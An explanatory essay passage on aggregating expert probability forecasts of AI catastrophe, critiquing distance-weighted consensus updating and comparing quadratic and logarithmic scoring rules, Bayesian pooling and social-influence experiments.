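Some extreme answers are mistakes. An expert may type 30% when they mean 0.3%, or answer a question about any AI disaster when the organiser asked about extinction. Others are strategic. If nine experts say 2% and the tenth, hoping for a bigger safety budget, changes their answer from 30% to 99%, the mean rises from 4.8% to 11.7%, while the distance-weighted consensus rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. Carvalho and Larson suspect that the plain mean did worse than their method on football because it gave extreme opinions too much weight.

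A majority may also deserve more than a proportional share of influence. Suppose that one of the two camps on the ten-expert panel is right, that both were equally plausible beforehand, and that each expert independently had a 61.3% chance of joining the correct one. An eight-to-two split then makes the majority's view about sixteen times as likely as the minority's, the same ratio the square rule gives. Under these assumptions, 3.6% is a sensible summary of the panel.

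But the match depends on the size of the panel. With eighty experts against twenty, the same assumptions would make the majority almost certainly right, but distance-weighted updating would still end at about 3.6%. Independence is also doubtful for AI risk, where people read the same reports and talk to one another. If the eight experts all took their 2% from one paper, they would provide little more evidence than a single expert. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also describes a different assumption, which fits the plain mean, that one expert is right and the organiser has no idea which. The two worried experts then have a 20% chance of including the right one, and the answer is 7.6%.

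Distance from the majority is also a crude test for mistakes. One participant in the 2022 tournament recalled forecasters who had given an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. An organiser can check for that kind of error directly, even when the answers are close to everyone else's. If the organiser suspects a typing error, they should email the expert, who can then correct or defend the number.

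### When the minority knows something

Discounting outliers fails when the minority has information that the majority lacks. A discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives two cases with identical numbers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The tenth person is wrong, and the mean of one in a hundred would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

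In the second case, the question is whether you will be infected within a year by a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people estimate one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and correctly says one in ten. With a very small epsilon, distance-weighted updating gives about one in 820 in both cases, which is more than 100,000 times too high for the lottery and about 80 times too low for the virus. No formula that takes only the ten numbers as input can get both cases right.

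An organiser could also look at the experts' past accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, point out that methods which ignore past accuracy assume that differences in experts' performance are random and don't persist. Distance-weighted updating is one of these methods, since its weights depend only on current opinions. But past accuracy has so far been little help in judging estimates of long-run AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the tournament's forecasters on the first 38 questions to resolve and found almost no correlation between their accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. An organiser therefore can't dismiss either the high or the low estimates as the work of poor forecasters.

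The same results include a case where the consensus was badly wrong. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, so anyone on either panel who thought it likely would have been an outlier.

Experts can also know about different parts of a problem. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, describes two economists who are asked whether an interest-rate rise would do only limited harm to both jobs and property. Laura, a labour-market specialist, gives a 90% chance of limited harm to jobs and 10% for property. Ray, a property specialist, gives 10% for jobs and 90% for property. Each arrives at 9% for both together, so they seem to agree, and distance-weighted updating would leave the 9% unchanged. If the organiser instead used each specialist's figure for their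 own field and treated the two as independent, the joint probability would be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The same kind of disagreement could go unnoticed on an AI panel. Two experts might both report 9% even if one thinks very powerful AI is likely this century but easy to control, and the other thinks it is unlikely but would be disastrous. Different estimates can be just as misleading. Suppose two experts both accept the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If one is sure progress will be slow and the other is sure it will be rapid, they will report 2% and 10%, and the method will merge these into 6%. Asking them how fast they expect AI to progress would reveal the source of their disagreement.

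Hill's remedy is to ask experts how confident they are in each judgement and let them give way first on those they hold least firmly. Laura would then keep most of her influence on jobs and lose most of her influence on property. In distance-weighted updating, an expert who is guessing moves as far as one who has spent years on the question if both start from the same number.

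## What the quadratic score rewards and what it does not

Carvalho and Larson justify giving more weight to close opinions by showing that an expert paid by the quadratic score expects to earn more by reporting a colleague's opinion that is close to their own than one that is far from it. But the expert expects to earn even more by reporting their own opinion, so the score doesn't explain why anyone would average their opinion with others'.

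### What a misreport costs

Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports q, where each is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. If outcome e occurs, the score is 2q(e) − Σq². The forecaster thinks that each outcome has probability p(e), and so expects a score of 2Σpq − Σq², where Σpq is the sum over all outcomes of p(e) times q(e). Write ‖p‖² for the sum of the squares of p, and ‖p − q‖² for the sum of the squared differences between p and q. The formula then becomes

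expected score = ‖p‖² − ‖p − q‖²

The first term depends only on what the forecaster believes. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which on a yes-or-no question is twice the squared difference between the reported and believed probabilities. This explains why the football contestant who believed 70% expected zero points from announcing either 90% or 50%. Both are 20 percentage points away from 70%, so both carry a penalty of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, or 16 points on the contest's scale, which equals the contestant's expected score for an honest report.

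The expected loss from reporting q when you believe p is zero only when q equals p. Reporting your true belief is therefore the only optimal choice, which is how Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define a strictly proper rule in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The loss also grows with the distance between belief and report. Daniel Friedman called a rule with this property *effective* in his 1983 paper *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, and showed that the quadratic score has it for a suitable measure of distance. The root-mean-square distance D from the weight formula is such a measure, because ‖p − q‖² is D² times the number of outcomes.

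Effectiveness is useful when forecasters can't report exactly what they believe. If a survey offers only 1%, 5% and 20%, a forecaster who believes 4% does best under the quadratic score by choosing 5%, the nearest option. In *Should Scoring Rules be “Effective”?* (1985), Robert Nau replied to Friedman that effectiveness amounts to strict properness plus a kind of transitivity, and that this transitivity is hard to justify as a requirement on behaviour. A distance is the same in both directions, so an effective rule links the preferences of different people. If Ann would rather report Bob's forecast than Carol's, and Carol would rather report Ann's than Bob's, then Bob must prefer Ann's to Carol's.

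### Ranking colleagues

Carvalho and Larson's Proposition 3 applies effectiveness to the weights. An expert gives one colleague more weight than another exactly when reporting the first colleague's opinion would earn the expert a higher expected score than reporting the second's. This follows from the formula for the expected score, because the weight and the expected score both fall as D grows.

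In the three-expert example, the expert who forecasts 90% gives a weight of 1.4% to the colleague at 20% and 1.1% to the colleague at 5%. On the football contest's scale, this expert expects to gain 64 points by reporting 90%, lose 132 by reporting 20%, and lose 225 by reporting 5%. The weights rank the two colleagues correctly, but the ranking matters only to an expert who has to submit someone else's forecast, which no one in the example has to do.

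The next table shows what each expert would expect from submitting the consensus of 31.75%, judged by the opinion they started with.

| Original opinion | Expected points from reporting it | Expected points from reporting 31.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64 | −72 |
| 5% | 81 | 52 |
| 20% | 36 | 30 |

All three experts expect to score worse by joining the consensus, and the first expects to lose 136 points. This loss is obscured because Carvalho and Larson apply Proposition 3 afresh in every round, treating the expert's latest opinion as the expert's belief. Suppose the first expert moved from 90% to 31.75% in thirty equal steps, sincerely adopting each new opinion before the next step. The expected loss would then appear to be only 0.15 points per step, or 4.5 points in total.

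An expert who really had come to believe 31.75% would get the best expected score by reporting it. But the score rewards experts only for reporting what they already believe, so any reason to change a belief has to come from somewhere else.

### Many weights fit the same ranking

Even if an expert had decided to average, Proposition 3 would not determine the weights. It requires only that nearer opinions get more weight, and 1/(ε + D) is one of infinitely many formulas that meet this requirement. The table applies four of them to the expert at 90%, with ε = 0.01 where ε appears.

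| Raw weight | Own opinion | Colleague at 20% | Colleague at 5% | Expert's opinion after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(ε + D) | 97.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 88.1% |
| 1/(ε + D²) | 96.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 87.5% |
| Expected score + 1 | 60.0% | 27.7% | 12.4% | 60.1% |
| e^(−D) | 52.0% | 25.8% | 22.2% | 53.1% |

Carvalho and Larson later used the third formula in a paper on peer review, *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013). They made each weight proportional to the score the expert would expect from reporting the colleague's opinion, plus a constant large enough to keep every weight positive. They then kept the weights fixed, as DeGroot did. In their example, two reviewers broadly agree and a third gives much higher marks, yet the final weights are 33.9%, 33.9% and 32.2%, so the result is almost a plain mean.

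For the opinions 90%, 5% and 20%, this formula gives a consensus of 33.3% if the constant is 1 and 37.7% if it is 10. The constant changes the consensus by more than four percentage points, even though adding the same amount to every score does not affect anyone's incentive to be honest or, as Carvalho and Larson prove, the ranking of colleagues.

The ranking doesn't even guarantee that the experts will agree. Proposition 3 requires only that two people who disagree each put more weight on their own opinion than on the other's. Ann and Bob always did this when they gave each other weights of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, yet they stayed at least 15 points apart forever.

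The score and the weights also differ in how they treat impossible outcomes. Reinhard Selten derived the quadratic score from four axioms, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) lists among them that adding an impossible outcome must not change the score. Adding one does change Carvalho and Larson's weights, because it shrinks every distance, even though every expected score stays the same.

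### Closeness as a sign of competence

Carvalho and Larson say that the preference for nearby opinions "follows naturally" from the score, but they don't claim that the score makes experts average their opinions. With Dimitrov, they also compare the updating to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point when revising an estimate. People may update this way, but psychologists usually class anchoring as a bias, so the comparison is a poor reason for an organiser to build such updating into a formula.

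A better defence is that closeness is a proxy for competence. An expert who wants to give more weight to better forecasters may know nothing about a colleague except their forecast. If the expert's forecast is p and the colleague's is q, the expert expects the colleague to score ‖p‖² − ‖p − q‖², which is higher the closer q is to p. If I am confident that an AI catastrophe has a 3% chance, a colleague who says 4% looks sensible and one who says 90% may have misread the question.

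But this test also ranks the expert who applies it as the best forecaster on the panel, so it gives them no reason to listen to anyone else. An expert who doubts their own opinion enough to consult others should also doubt a measure of competence that depends on that opinion being right. Sceptics and pessimists would each rate colleagues who share their view as competent, without learning anything about how well those colleagues forecast.

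### What a colleague's opinion is worth

For a Bayesian, a colleague's opinion is a piece of evidence, like a reading from an instrument. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, write the rule as

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the colleague would hold this opinion if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability that they would hold it if the event isn't. Suppose an expert at 2% learns that a colleague says 30%. If the expert thinks the colleague is five times as likely to say this when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, the odds rise from 1:49 to 5:49, or 9.3%. If the colleague says 30% about every danger, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the expert should stay at 2%, even though the distance between the two opinions is the same.

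An expert can also learn from a colleague who agrees. Suppose two experts would both have put the risk at 1%, and each then found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 3%. Each piece of evidence roughly tripled the odds, so together they multiply the odds by about nine, and both experts should move to 8.7%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect *synergy*. Averaging cannot produce it, because any average of 3% and 3% is 3%. If both experts had read the same report, they should stay at 3%.

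Full Bayesian updating is hard because an expert would have to estimate how likely each colleague is to hold every possible opinion. Easwaran and colleagues offer a shortcut called Upco, which multiplies the experts' odds together. Two experts at 70% would both move to 84.5%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) notes that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own.

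An organiser would have to use Upco carefully for AI catastrophe. In its simplest form, it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so it counts two estimates of 3% as separate pieces of evidence against a catastrophe and combines them into about 0.1%. Easwaran and colleagues describe a version that allows for shared background knowledge, which could also give the 8.7% above under the right background assumptions. So two experts who both say 3% could justify 0.1%, 3% or 8.7%, depending on the background knowledge and evidence behind their answers. Distance-weighted updating would return 3% every time, because it doesn't take these into account.

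### The logarithmic score

The main rival of the quadratic score is the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper. Someone who believes p and reports q expects to lose

expected logarithmic loss = Σ p ln(p/q)

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The table compares the two losses. Its middle rows use the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, and its last row uses the medians for an AI catastrophe.

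| Belief | Report | Expected quadratic loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.62% | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| 3% | 0.38% | 0.0014 | 0.036 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.0014 | 0.019 |
| 12% | 2.13% | 0.019 | 0.114 |

Under the quadratic score, an expert who believes extinction has a 3% chance but reports 0.38% loses no more on average than someone who gives a fair coin a 52.62% chance of heads, because both reports are off by 2.62 percentage points. In the football contest, where a perfect forecast earns 100 points, each would lose about a quarter of a point. Under a logarithmic score, the expert would lose about 26 times as much as the person forecasting the coin toss.

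The logarithmic loss also depends on the direction of the error. The penalty for understating a 3% risk as 0.38% is about twice the penalty for overstating a 0.38% risk as 3%. Bickel (2007) reports in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that Selten regarded symmetry as a virtue and proved that only the quadratic score has it.

Changing the score can reverse the ranking in Proposition 3. Suppose an expert at 3% has one colleague at 0.38% and another at 9%. Under the quadratic score, the expert would rather report 0.38%, which is less than half as far away in percentage points. Under the logarithmic score, the expert would prefer 9%, with an expected loss of 0.029 instead of 0.036. An organiser who pays by the logarithmic score therefore can't use Proposition 3 to justify Carvalho and Larson's weights. Changing the measure of distance wouldn't help,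 because Nau showed that the logarithmic score isn't effective for any such measure. The more general method of Carvalho and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it needs a score with a lower limit, which the logarithmic score lacks.

On questions with three or more outcomes, the quadratic score can also favour the forecaster who gave the truth a lower probability. For example, two experts might forecast whether artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2040, between 2040 and 2060, or later. The first gives probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the second gives 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%. If it arrives before 2040, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.55, because the quadratic score penalises the first for putting 50% on a single wrong outcome. The logarithmic score would rank the first expert higher.

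For ordinary questions, the choice between the two rules seldom matters much. Bickel examined five years of a Stanford course in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the answers on a multiple-choice exam. The students finished in nearly the same order under both rules, with a rank correlation of 0.991 between their total scores.

The case for the logarithmic score is stronger when differences between small probabilities matter. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* gives the example of a hurricane. A 0.1% chance might justify doing nothing, a 1% chance significant preparations, and a 10% chance an evacuation. AI catastrophe is more like this than like the work of a consultant looking for close election races, who needn't care whether a hopeless candidate has a 0.1% or a 1% chance. McCutcheon goes further and argues that the logarithmic score should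 be the clear favourite in general.

Awkwardly, the logarithmic score gives minus infinity to a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, whereas the worst possible quadratic score is −1.

### Matching the pool to the score

The quadratic score supports averaging in some situations. Suppose the three experts at 90%, 5% and 20% have to submit one joint forecast and will split the payment equally. The forecast with the highest expected score, averaged over the three, is their plain mean of 38.33%. The same is true under the logarithmic score or any other strictly proper score, because the average of their expected scores for any forecast equals the expected score of a single person who believes 38.33%. Such a panel would therefore have no reason to choose 31.75%.

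The philosopher Sarah Moss has proposed that people who disagree should compromise in roughly this way, by choosing the opinion that does best on average by their own standards of accuracy. Staffel objects that this can make them inconsistent over time. Suppose Ann is at 10% and Bob at 40%, and both are about to see evidence that doubles the odds. If they average first, they both move to 25%, and the evidence then moves them to 40%. If they see the evidence first, they move to 18.2% and 57.1%, which average 37.7%. They could agree on the order in advance, but Staffel concludes that such agreements would not be stable.

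*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* gives another argument for averaging. Imagine a contestant who knows nothing about football and hires Ann and Bob, promising each of them half of what their own forecast would have earned. If the contestant submits the mean of their forecasts, a 25% chance that the home team wins, the profit is 9 points whether the team wins or loses. Submitting 30% would gain 38 points if the team wins but lose 2 if it doesn't. No other forecast guarantees as large a profit as the mean.

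Under the logarithmic score, the contestant's safest forecast is instead the *logarithmic pool*, which is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. For Ann and Bob this gives 21.4%. Each score has a matching pool, which is the forecast that gives the experts' reports the smallest average expected loss when that loss is calculated using the forecast's own probabilities. The quadratic score matches the linear pool, and the logarithmic score matches the logarithmic pool.

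On a yes-or-no question with equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds, which is the rule Samotsvety used to get 9.7%. This pool avoids the problem Staffel raises, because doubling everyone's odds before pooling gives the same result as doubling the pooled odds afterward.

The two pools differ most when someone gives a very low probability. If one weather model gives a 0.1% chance of a hurricane and another gives 20%, the linear pool gives about 10% and the logarithmic pool 1.6%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* defends the lower figure by arguing that a calibrated model must have good evidence to give 0.1%. Weather models have long records that show whether they are calibrated, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe, so an expert's 0.1% might reflect strong evidence or a failure of imagination.

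These results take the weights as given, whichever pool the organiser picks. The weights are supposed to express how much the organiser trusts each expert, and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows how to learn them by adjusting them after each of a long series of questions. An expert would then gain influence by forecasting accurately, even if their forecasts were far from everyone else's, but only if the questions resolve.

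## When agreement makes a group more accurate

Once a question resolves, an organiser can check whether the panel became more accurate as its members came to agree, and often it did not. Members can move closer to one another, and on average closer to the truth, without making the group's mean more accurate.

### Error and spread

Suppose a jar holds 50 sweets and three people guess 30, 60 and 90. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The mean guess is 60, so its squared error is only 100. The difference of 600 is the variance of the guesses, their average squared distance from the mean. The same relation holds for any set of guesses:

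squared error of the mean = average individual squared error − variance

Suppose the three then talk until they all say 60. The average squared error of their individual guesses falls from 700 to 100, so the members have become more accurate on average. But this improvement comes entirely from the variance, which falls from 600 to zero. The mean is still ten sweets too high, so anyone who had averaged the original guesses would have gained nothing from the conversation. Unanimous agreement on 55 would have reduced the squared error of the mean to 25, while unanimous agreement on 75 would have raised it to 625.

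*The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) describes social influence as helpful when it reduces the average individual error and harmful when it reduces diversity. Influence usually does both, so the group becomes more accurate only if average error falls by more than diversity does, which happens when the centre of the group's estimates moves towards the truth.

Krüger (2025), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that the same relation holds for probability forecasts under the Brier score and a wider family of scores that excludes the logarithmic score. The table applies this relation to the three experts at 90%, 5% and 20%, with rounded figures.

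| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual squared error | 0.518 | 0.284 |
| Variance | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Squared error of the plain mean, 38.33% | 0.380 | 0.147 |
| Squared error of the distance-weighted consensus, 31.75% | 0.466 | 0.101 |

The consensus scores better than the mean if the event doesn't happen and worse if it does. On average it scores better if the true probability is below about 35%, halfway between the consensus and the mean. The whole effect comes from moving the centre of the experts' forecasts by six and a half points, and none of it from closing the 85-point gap between them.

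Closing the gap does make experts who were fairly confident but disagreed look unsure and in agreement. Someone who believes a probability p expects a squared error of p(1 − p), which measures how unsure they are. This averages 0.099 for the three experts but is 0.236 for their plain mean, and the extra 0.137 comes from their disagreement. The consensus of 31.75% has an uncertainty of 0.217, all of which now appears to be each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement can be a large part of a pooled forecast's uncertainty. Krüger found that it made up 41% on average in a survey of American consumers' inflation forecasts.

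### The football test

Carvalho and Larson tested distance-weighted updating on forecasts of 267 American football games from the 2005–06 season. The forecasts came from 519 contestants, about 432 of whom gave a probability for a typical game. The team the method favoured won 185 of the games (69.29%), compared with 180 (67.42%) for the plain average.

A lead of five games is weak evidence. The two methods can pick different winners only when their combined forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50%, and Carvalho and Larson don't report how often this happened. If the methods picked different winners in fifteen games and distance-weighted updating was right in ten of them, coin flips would get at least ten right about 15% of the time.

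Their other measure was absolute error, the probability that a forecast gave to the losing team. It averaged 0.4115 for distance-weighted updating and 0.4176 for the plain average, and according to a significance test, so consistent a difference would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. But absolute error rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes a team has a 70% chance of winning expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. So a method can do better on this measure just by moving its forecasts away from 50%.

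A third method in the test showed the opposite effect. It picked 183 winners, three more than the plain average, but its absolute error was worse, at 0.4295, because its forecasts stayed closer to 50%.

Carvalho and Larson don't report a quadratic score for any of the pools, which is odd because they use that score to justify their weights. But their published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate the average squared error, which is about 0.2022 for distance-weighted updating and 0.2027 for the plain average. On the contest's scale, these errors are equivalent to 19.1 and 18.9 points a game. Distance-weighted updating beats the plain average by 1.5% in absolute error but only 0.3% in squared error.

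The same figures show that the method's forecasts lay about 8% further from 50% than the plain averages did. If an organiser had kept the plain averages and stretched each one away from 50% by that much, the absolute error would have been 0.4113 and the squared error 0.2020, both the same as with distance-weighted updating. Stretching can't change which team is the favourite, so it explains everything except the five games, and it would have needed no agreement among the contestants. Baron, Mellers and colleagues expected such stretching to help more generally, because random errors pull averages towards 50%.

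*An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* (Dani, Madani and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger test on five years of football forecasts, covering 1,319 games. The researchers found simple averaging hard to beat at picking winners, but saw room to reduce squared error. The most consistent gains over averaging came from an algorithm that estimated how variable each forecaster's predictions were, which was possible because the forecasters had long records.

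Football is also an easy test for a method that favours majorities. The odds are often near even, both results are common, and a season supplies hundreds of outcomes. On AI extinction, nearly every panel's combined forecast would be far below 50%, so all methods would pick the same outcome. Absolute error would be misleading, because it can favour forecasts that are too low. In the panel with eight experts at 2% and two at 30%, the mean is 7.6%. If that were the true probability, the mean would have an expected absolute error of 0.140, while the distance-weighted figure of 3.6% would have one of 0.107. The distance-weighted method would look better even though the mean was exactly right, and a forecast of zero would look better still.

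### What happens when people see one another's answers

Experiments on real people are a better guide to whether convergence brings accuracy. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, who sat at separate computers in groups of twelve. They answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and nothing on the rest. The researchers paid for accuracy in every round, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

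When students in groups of twelve saw one another's answers, the spread of those answers had fallen sharply by the fifth round, but the error of the group's centre had hardly changed. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Counting outwards from the middle, it took about one more answer on each side to enclose the truth than in groups without contact. The students nevertheless became more confident.

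The small improvement may have been luck. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the students' first answers had a mean of 2,644 and a geometric mean of 132. Showing students the mean therefore pulled typical answers upwards, which happened to be the right direction. In *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017), a model of people who tend to guess low predicts that a moderate amount of false information could make the group more accurate by offsetting that bias.

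Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing other people's answers made some groups more accurate. They put people into online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered once alone, then revised twice. In an equal network, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. In a star network, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers. The table gives the error of the group's mean, in standard deviations of the first answers.

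| Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Equal network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person on the truth's side of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central person on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |

In the equal networks, the mean improved in 12 of 13 trials because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours' answers. But the spread in these networks fell by 43%, from 0.96 to 0.55, while the error of the mean fell by only 11%, so most of the convergence did not make the mean more accurate.

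A larger experiment, reported in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), did not confirm even this modest benefit. The 4,000 participants worked in groups of 20, and each group answered one of ten questions. In half of the groups, people saw one another's estimates and revised their own four times, much as in early laboratory versions of Delphi. In the other half, they chatted for three minutes. The mean estimate became more accurate in 45% of the groups that exchanged estimates and 54% of those that chatted, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

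Whether discussion helped depended mostly on where people started. It improved the mean in 69% of groups where most members began on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, but in only 40% of groups where most began on the other side. Groups also did better when their most talkative member was on the same side as the truth, though talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

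Distance-weighted updating has a similar weakness. Since it favours the larger of two camps, it can help only if that camp and the truth lie on the same side of the mean. Moving the ten-expert panel from 7.6% to 3.6% improves the forecast if the true probability is below about 5.6%, but nobody can look up the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

The method also lacks the mechanism that helped in the 2017 experiment, because it ignores how well informed each expert is. It doesn't match how people respond to one another, either. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* reports that people became more sensitive to the group's estimate when it was further from their own, whereas Carvalho and Larson assume that people discount distant opinions.

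Giving a few people more influence can still help when the plain mean is inaccurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few guesses were far too high, as with Swiss population density, those guesses dominated the mean. Unequal influence then tended to make the group more accurate, because a randomly chosen influential person was unlikely to have made one of them. When the guesses were more evenly distributed, unequal influence made the group less accurate. Estimates of AI risk are often lopsided too, with most answers low and a few very high. But while the researcher in a guessing game knows that the very high answers are wrong, the high answers on an AI panel might come from the best-informed people.

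Seeing an average also seems to be less useful than seeing individual estimates. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020), the group's median became marginally more accurate when people saw several estimates, but did not improve when they saw one aggregated figure.

Exchanging reasons may work better than either. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), a large live audience answered eight questions, and the crowd's combined answer became more accurate after discussion in small separate groups. Keeping the groups apart probably matters, because one persuasive person can then mislead only a few others. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found the same pattern in language models that used photographs to estimate how many plastic disks were in a jar. The models' estimates improved a little when they saw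 one another's numbers and much more when they deliberated.

All of these tasks have a definite answer that ordinary people can partly see or half remember, and the errors of many guessers tend to cancel out. But forecasters of an unprecedented disaster may all share the same error, so an organiser can't use these experiments to estimate how often agreement about AI risk will be right. They show that when the spread of estimates falls sharply, the group's accuracy can improve, worsen or stay the same.

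### When rational people should agree

There is an old argument that persistent disagreement is a sign of a mistake. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people have a *common prior*, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. A common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If Bob still says 40% after hearing that Ann says 10%, Ann should infer that he has evidence she lacks, and he should reason the same way about her, so at least one of them should revise.

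Aumann's agents agree because they learn from each other's announcements, and the number they settle on depends on what they know. His result therefore doesn't support distance-weighted updating, which always ends in agreement but ignores what the experts know.

Even ideal reasoners can agree on an inaccurate estimate. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50%, so they agree at once, but they would know the answer if they showed each other their coins. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that experts who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything they know, provided that their information has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra piece helps less when someone already has others. The coins don't meet this condition,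 because seeing one is useful only to someone who has seen the other. Evidence about AI can work the same way. Knowing that a system has learned to copy itself may matter little until someone else reveals that its monitoring has failed.

For AI catastrophe, the weak point is the assumption that experts share a common prior. Suppose one expert starts at 1% and another at 20%, and both then see evidence that triples the odds. They move to 2.9% and 42.9%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. The ratio of their odds hasn't changed, and shared evidence won't change it as long as they agree on how strong that evidence is. For weather or football, long records push people towards similar starting points. For an event without precedent, different starting points may account for most of the disagreement. Romeijn (2020),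 in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, notes that one might reject the common-prior assumption as too strict or even unrealistic.

Romeijn's main subject is what a weight in an average could mean to someone who updates by Bayes' rule. If Ann believes r, Bob believes q, and Ann gives Bob a weight of w, her new opinion is

r* = wq + (1 − w)r

Romeijn shows that a Bayesian can reproduce this formula, but only if she has particular expectations. Before Ann hears Bob's number, she must expect it to equal her own on average, because otherwise she should already have changed her mind.

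The weight then has a concrete meaning. If Bob were nearly certain either way and simply said yes or no to whether the event will happen, the weight would be the chance that he says yes if the event is going to happen, minus the chance that he says yes if it isn't. Romeijn suggests finding the weight by asking Ann how likely Bob is to make each of two mistakes. If she thinks he would miss a real catastrophe 45% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, his weight is 1 − 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.5. If her own probability is 10% and he says 40%, she should then move to 25%.

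Under distance-weighted updating with an epsilon of 0.01, Ann's weight on Bob rises from 3% to 50%. On Romeijn's reading, this means she first thought Bob could barely tell a real danger from a false one and now thinks he is fairly reliable, even though she has no new evidence about him.

With more than two people, an average can't account for the relations between the experts, even if its weights are well chosen. The two experts from earlier began at 1%, found separate evidence, and each reached 3%, so their combined estimate should be 8.7%. If a third expert is also at 3%, but only from reading the same report as the second, the combined estimate should still be 8.7%. Someone who mistook the third opinion for independent evidence would go to 22.5%.

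Experts can make the same mistake over repeated rounds. If Bob raises his estimate from 3% to 5% because he heard Ann's argument, Ann can learn something from how strongly he reacted, but she shouldn't count his increase as a new reason to worry. To avoid double counting, experts have to say where their numbers came from.

### A test for premature agreement

An organiser can check whether new information or a gain in accuracy justifies a fall in spread, but only by planning for it before the experts see one another's answers:

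1. Ask each expert privately for a probability, the main evidence behind it, and the estimates it depends on, such as the chance of very powerful AI by a given date and the chance of disaster if it arrives.
2. Add several dozen questions that will resolve within a year, and put them through exactly the same procedure.
3. Divide the panel at random. One group sees the others' reasons without their numbers, another sees the numbers without the reasons, and a third answers again without seeing anything.
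4. Ask everyone who changes their answer what changed their mind, and repeat the original question in private a few weeks later.
5. When the short questions resolve, compare the average individual error, the variance and the error of the mean before and after the exchange.

The last step guards against mistaking an improvement in individual accuracy for an improvement in the group's mean forecast. Suppose the average individual squared error on the short questions falls from 0.25 to 0.18, while the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.02. The experts have become more accurate on average, but the squared error of their mean is 0.16 both before and after the exchange. The organiser has lost information about their disagreement without getting a more accurate group forecast.

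Comparing the groups in step 3 helps explain why the spread fell. If it falls as much among people who saw only numbers as among those who saw only reasons, argument probably had little to do with it. The fall could still reflect learning, because a colleague's number can be evidence, and numbers alone did help in the equal networks of 2017. But it is damning if the mean on the short questions is no more accurate than in the group that saw nothing. If the private answers in step 4 move back towards the original ones, the experts were conforming, and the organiser should publish the wider range.

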